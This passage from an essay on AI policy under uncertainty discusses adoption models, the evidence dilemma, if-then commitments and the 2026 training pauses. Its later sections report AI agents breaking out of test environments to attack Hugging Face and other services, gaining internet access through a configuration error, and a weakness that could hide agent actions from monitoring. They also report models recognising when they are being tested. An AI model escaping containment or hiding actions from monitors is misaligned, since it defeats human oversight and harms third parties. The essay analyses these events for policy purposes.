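Both advancing AI and holding it back can cause irreversible losses. A company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, and schools that have rebuilt their teaching around language models may be unable to go back. But deaths from a disease that AI would have helped to cure are also permanent, and a careful developer that gives up its lead may never regain it. Laws can be hard to reverse too, and the OECD recognises that policy costs may be irreversible. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. This is sensible advice for measures that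 rule out very little, such as hiring experts for government, but it helps less with a ban or a release, where keeping one option open may close another.

### Learning without adopting

The town in the example learns what the marsh is worth whether or not it drains any of the marsh. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value* and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. Economists now disagree about whether the assumption holds for AI.

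Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it does. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. A sector should switch only when

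extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if a disaster comes and the sector can't switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ a little, so sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors.

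The surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large. This is because the damage would grow with the technology's abilities, and when the long-run gains are enormous, a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years at the lower rate, or the first nine at the higher one. Part of this delay comes from their assumption that the two technologies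 start out equally good, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. The rest comes from slow learning, since 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to about 8%.

Firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

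One defence of independent learning is that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls independent learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, a larger damage d. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the fraction of full adoption reached in that period, so full adoption would be certain to reveal any harm.

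The table shows how much AI a society should adopt in the first period if b is 1 and d is 4, which are illustrative values. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and a lab has a 50% chance of finding a harm if one exists.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Lab learning, irreversible adoption | Learning by doing, irreversible adoption | Learning by doing, reversible adoption |
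|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | None | 69% | Full |
| 27% | None | None | 45% | Full |
| 35% | None | None | None | Full |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 20%, society should hold off on adoption entirely when it can learn in the lab and can't reverse adoption. It should adopt at full speed when it can learn only by doing and can reverse adoption. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing turns full adoption into partial adoption at a 20% chance of harm, and at 27% it justifies some adoption where there would otherwise be none.

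If adoption is reversible, the highest acceptable chance of harm is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. Here that is 39%. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%, but on his own assumptions society would expect to lose by adopting AI when the chance of harm is that high. His general conclusion still holds with a plus sign.

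Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can live through and learn from. Nobody could use his method to learn whether AI will cause extinction. His distinction favours adoption most clearly under C (normal technology), where harm shows up in use and people can correct it. Under B (gradual loss of control), people may also have to learn by doing, because a laboratory can't show how a state will treat citizens it no longer needs. But they might not be able to undo what they had done, so the case for partial adoption fits better.

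Under A, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on whether developers can learn about takeover in the lab. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which shows that they can learn something there. But the agents got out and harmed another company, so the lab isn't always separate from the world.

Some policies fall between acting now and waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether developers may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After the experiment, the regulator would decide whether they may release the algorithm or must withdraw it.

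### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would itself scale up the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. The limit rises or falls as evidence arrives. The firm may always go slower, but because it is keener on the technology than society is, it will do so only for a good reason, such as private information about a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows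 and however it learns.

They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator will never later prefer to replace it. A promised ten-year ban on a technology is not time-consistent, because after two years of reassuring evidence the regulator would want to lift it, and firms would know that in advance.

The proof covers one regulator and one firm. A national regulator that slows its own firms while foreign ones carry on faces a different problem, because the technology advances anyway. To set the speed limit, a regulator also needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous, so this approach doesn't avoid the dispute over how much weight to give each rival model.

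### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious danger. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

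Evidence about AI can also go out of date while a government waits for it. Bengio and colleagues note that, over about a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from ones that would take a person under ten minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. A study that runs for a year may therefore describe systems that few people still use. Bengio and colleagues' own assessment, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. By the time of the Hugging Face attack in July, that evidence was more than seven months old. The attack doesn't refute the conclusion, but it gave people a reason to check it again.

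Tests may also become less informative just when governments need them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now recognise more often when they are being tested, and that pre-release results don't reliably predict how a model will behave after release. Waiting for a better test is reasonable only if someone is likely to produce one.

Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay. This can happen in the illustrative example with only two models, takeover and normal technology, where the government should impose strict limits once the weight on takeover passes 27%. Suppose the weight starts at 30%, but the government insists on 90% before it acts. One positive result from the test raises the weight to 63%, at which point ordinary regulation has an expected loss about 20 points higher than strict limits.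 The government would still wait, because it needs three positive results in a row to reach 90%. Even if a takeover were coming, the chance of getting all three would be only about 51%.

Demanding proof that AI is safe is the same error in the other direction, because it also sets the standard of proof without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want policy both to follow evidence and to produce it. They treat disagreement among experts as a reason for policymakers to speed up the search for evidence. At least one prominent sceptic of drastic restrictions supports this, since Narayanan is a co-author. Beckwith's (2025) summary of the article, *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, adds that what counts as credible evidence varies across areas of AI policy. A government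 should therefore say early on what evidence it would accept.

Casper and colleagues' warning is compatible with this, as long as the government doesn't treat collecting evidence as a substitute for every other measure. For example, a duty to report dangerous incidents restricts developers very little and could produce evidence sooner. If it raised the chance that the illustrative test finishes in time from 50% to 80%, it would be worth 1.3 points, before subtracting its own downsides and assuming the hedging option isn't available.

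### Promises to act on a result

Evidence that arrives in time is still useless if nobody acts on it. A company or government can try to prevent this by making an if-then commitment, stating in advance what it will do if it observes a particular result. For example, a developer might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can break out of a secure computer system, and to resume only when an outside evaluator has approved better safeguards. The concerned and sceptical advisers made this kind of commitment when they agreed to let the test decide.

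According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary, but a few governments have begun to make some of them law.

In the illustrative example without the hedging option, suppose the government keeps ordinary regulation for now, promises strict limits if the test is positive, and gets the result before any harm occurs.

| Plan | Expected loss |
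|---|---|
| Keep ordinary regulation whatever happens | 28 |
| Impose strict limits now | 22.5 |
| Wait, and certainly keep the promise | 19.6 |
| Wait, with an even chance of keeping the promise | 23.8 |

The promise is better than acting now only if the government is more than about 65% likely to keep it. A concerned adviser who doubts that the government would keep its promise therefore has good reason to ask for strict limits today, even if she agrees that the test is accurate.

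A promise is hardest to keep when the result is bad, because by then a developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model and its competitors may be close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news outlet Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

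A reasonable argument for this exception is that a pause may not make anyone safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But the old pledge was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it under pressure from competitors, when the temptation to drop it is greatest. Under the new condition, the response also depends on how well a rival is doing, so two identical test results could lead to a pause in one year and not in the next.

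### The pauses of 2026

The companies did stop some work that summer. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer to gather more evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

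In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI learned from this second pause that AI agents could break out of its research systems. It had teams of agents try, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so finding it also helped people outside the company. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before it resumed training.

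These results are mostly about containment. They show how an agent could get out but give little evidence about why it would try, so they do little to distinguish takeover from normal technology. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had learned enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

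The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept real setbacks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But both pauses were short and followed break-outs, which are much harder to ignore than a bad test score, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a laboratory result. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the pressure on any company that slows down alone.

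Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to gain a year or two. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for the other two measures.

How much a year or two is worth depends on what people do with it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years of waiting without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20% to 18.4%. Research could achieve much more. If the extra time raised the illustrative test's chance of finishing before the government's decision deadline from 50% to 90%, it would be worth about 1.8 points without the hedging option. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a slower pace also gives people time to develop protections,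 which could be valuable even if no test showed which model was right.

Both benefits shrink if other developers carry on at full speed, because the government may then have to choose as soon as before. Coordination is therefore central to Amodei's proposal, but no company can arrange it alone. Outside evaluators are easier to arrange. They could check whether a company had met its own conditions for ending a pause, starting with the repairs that METR and Redwood haven't yet verified.
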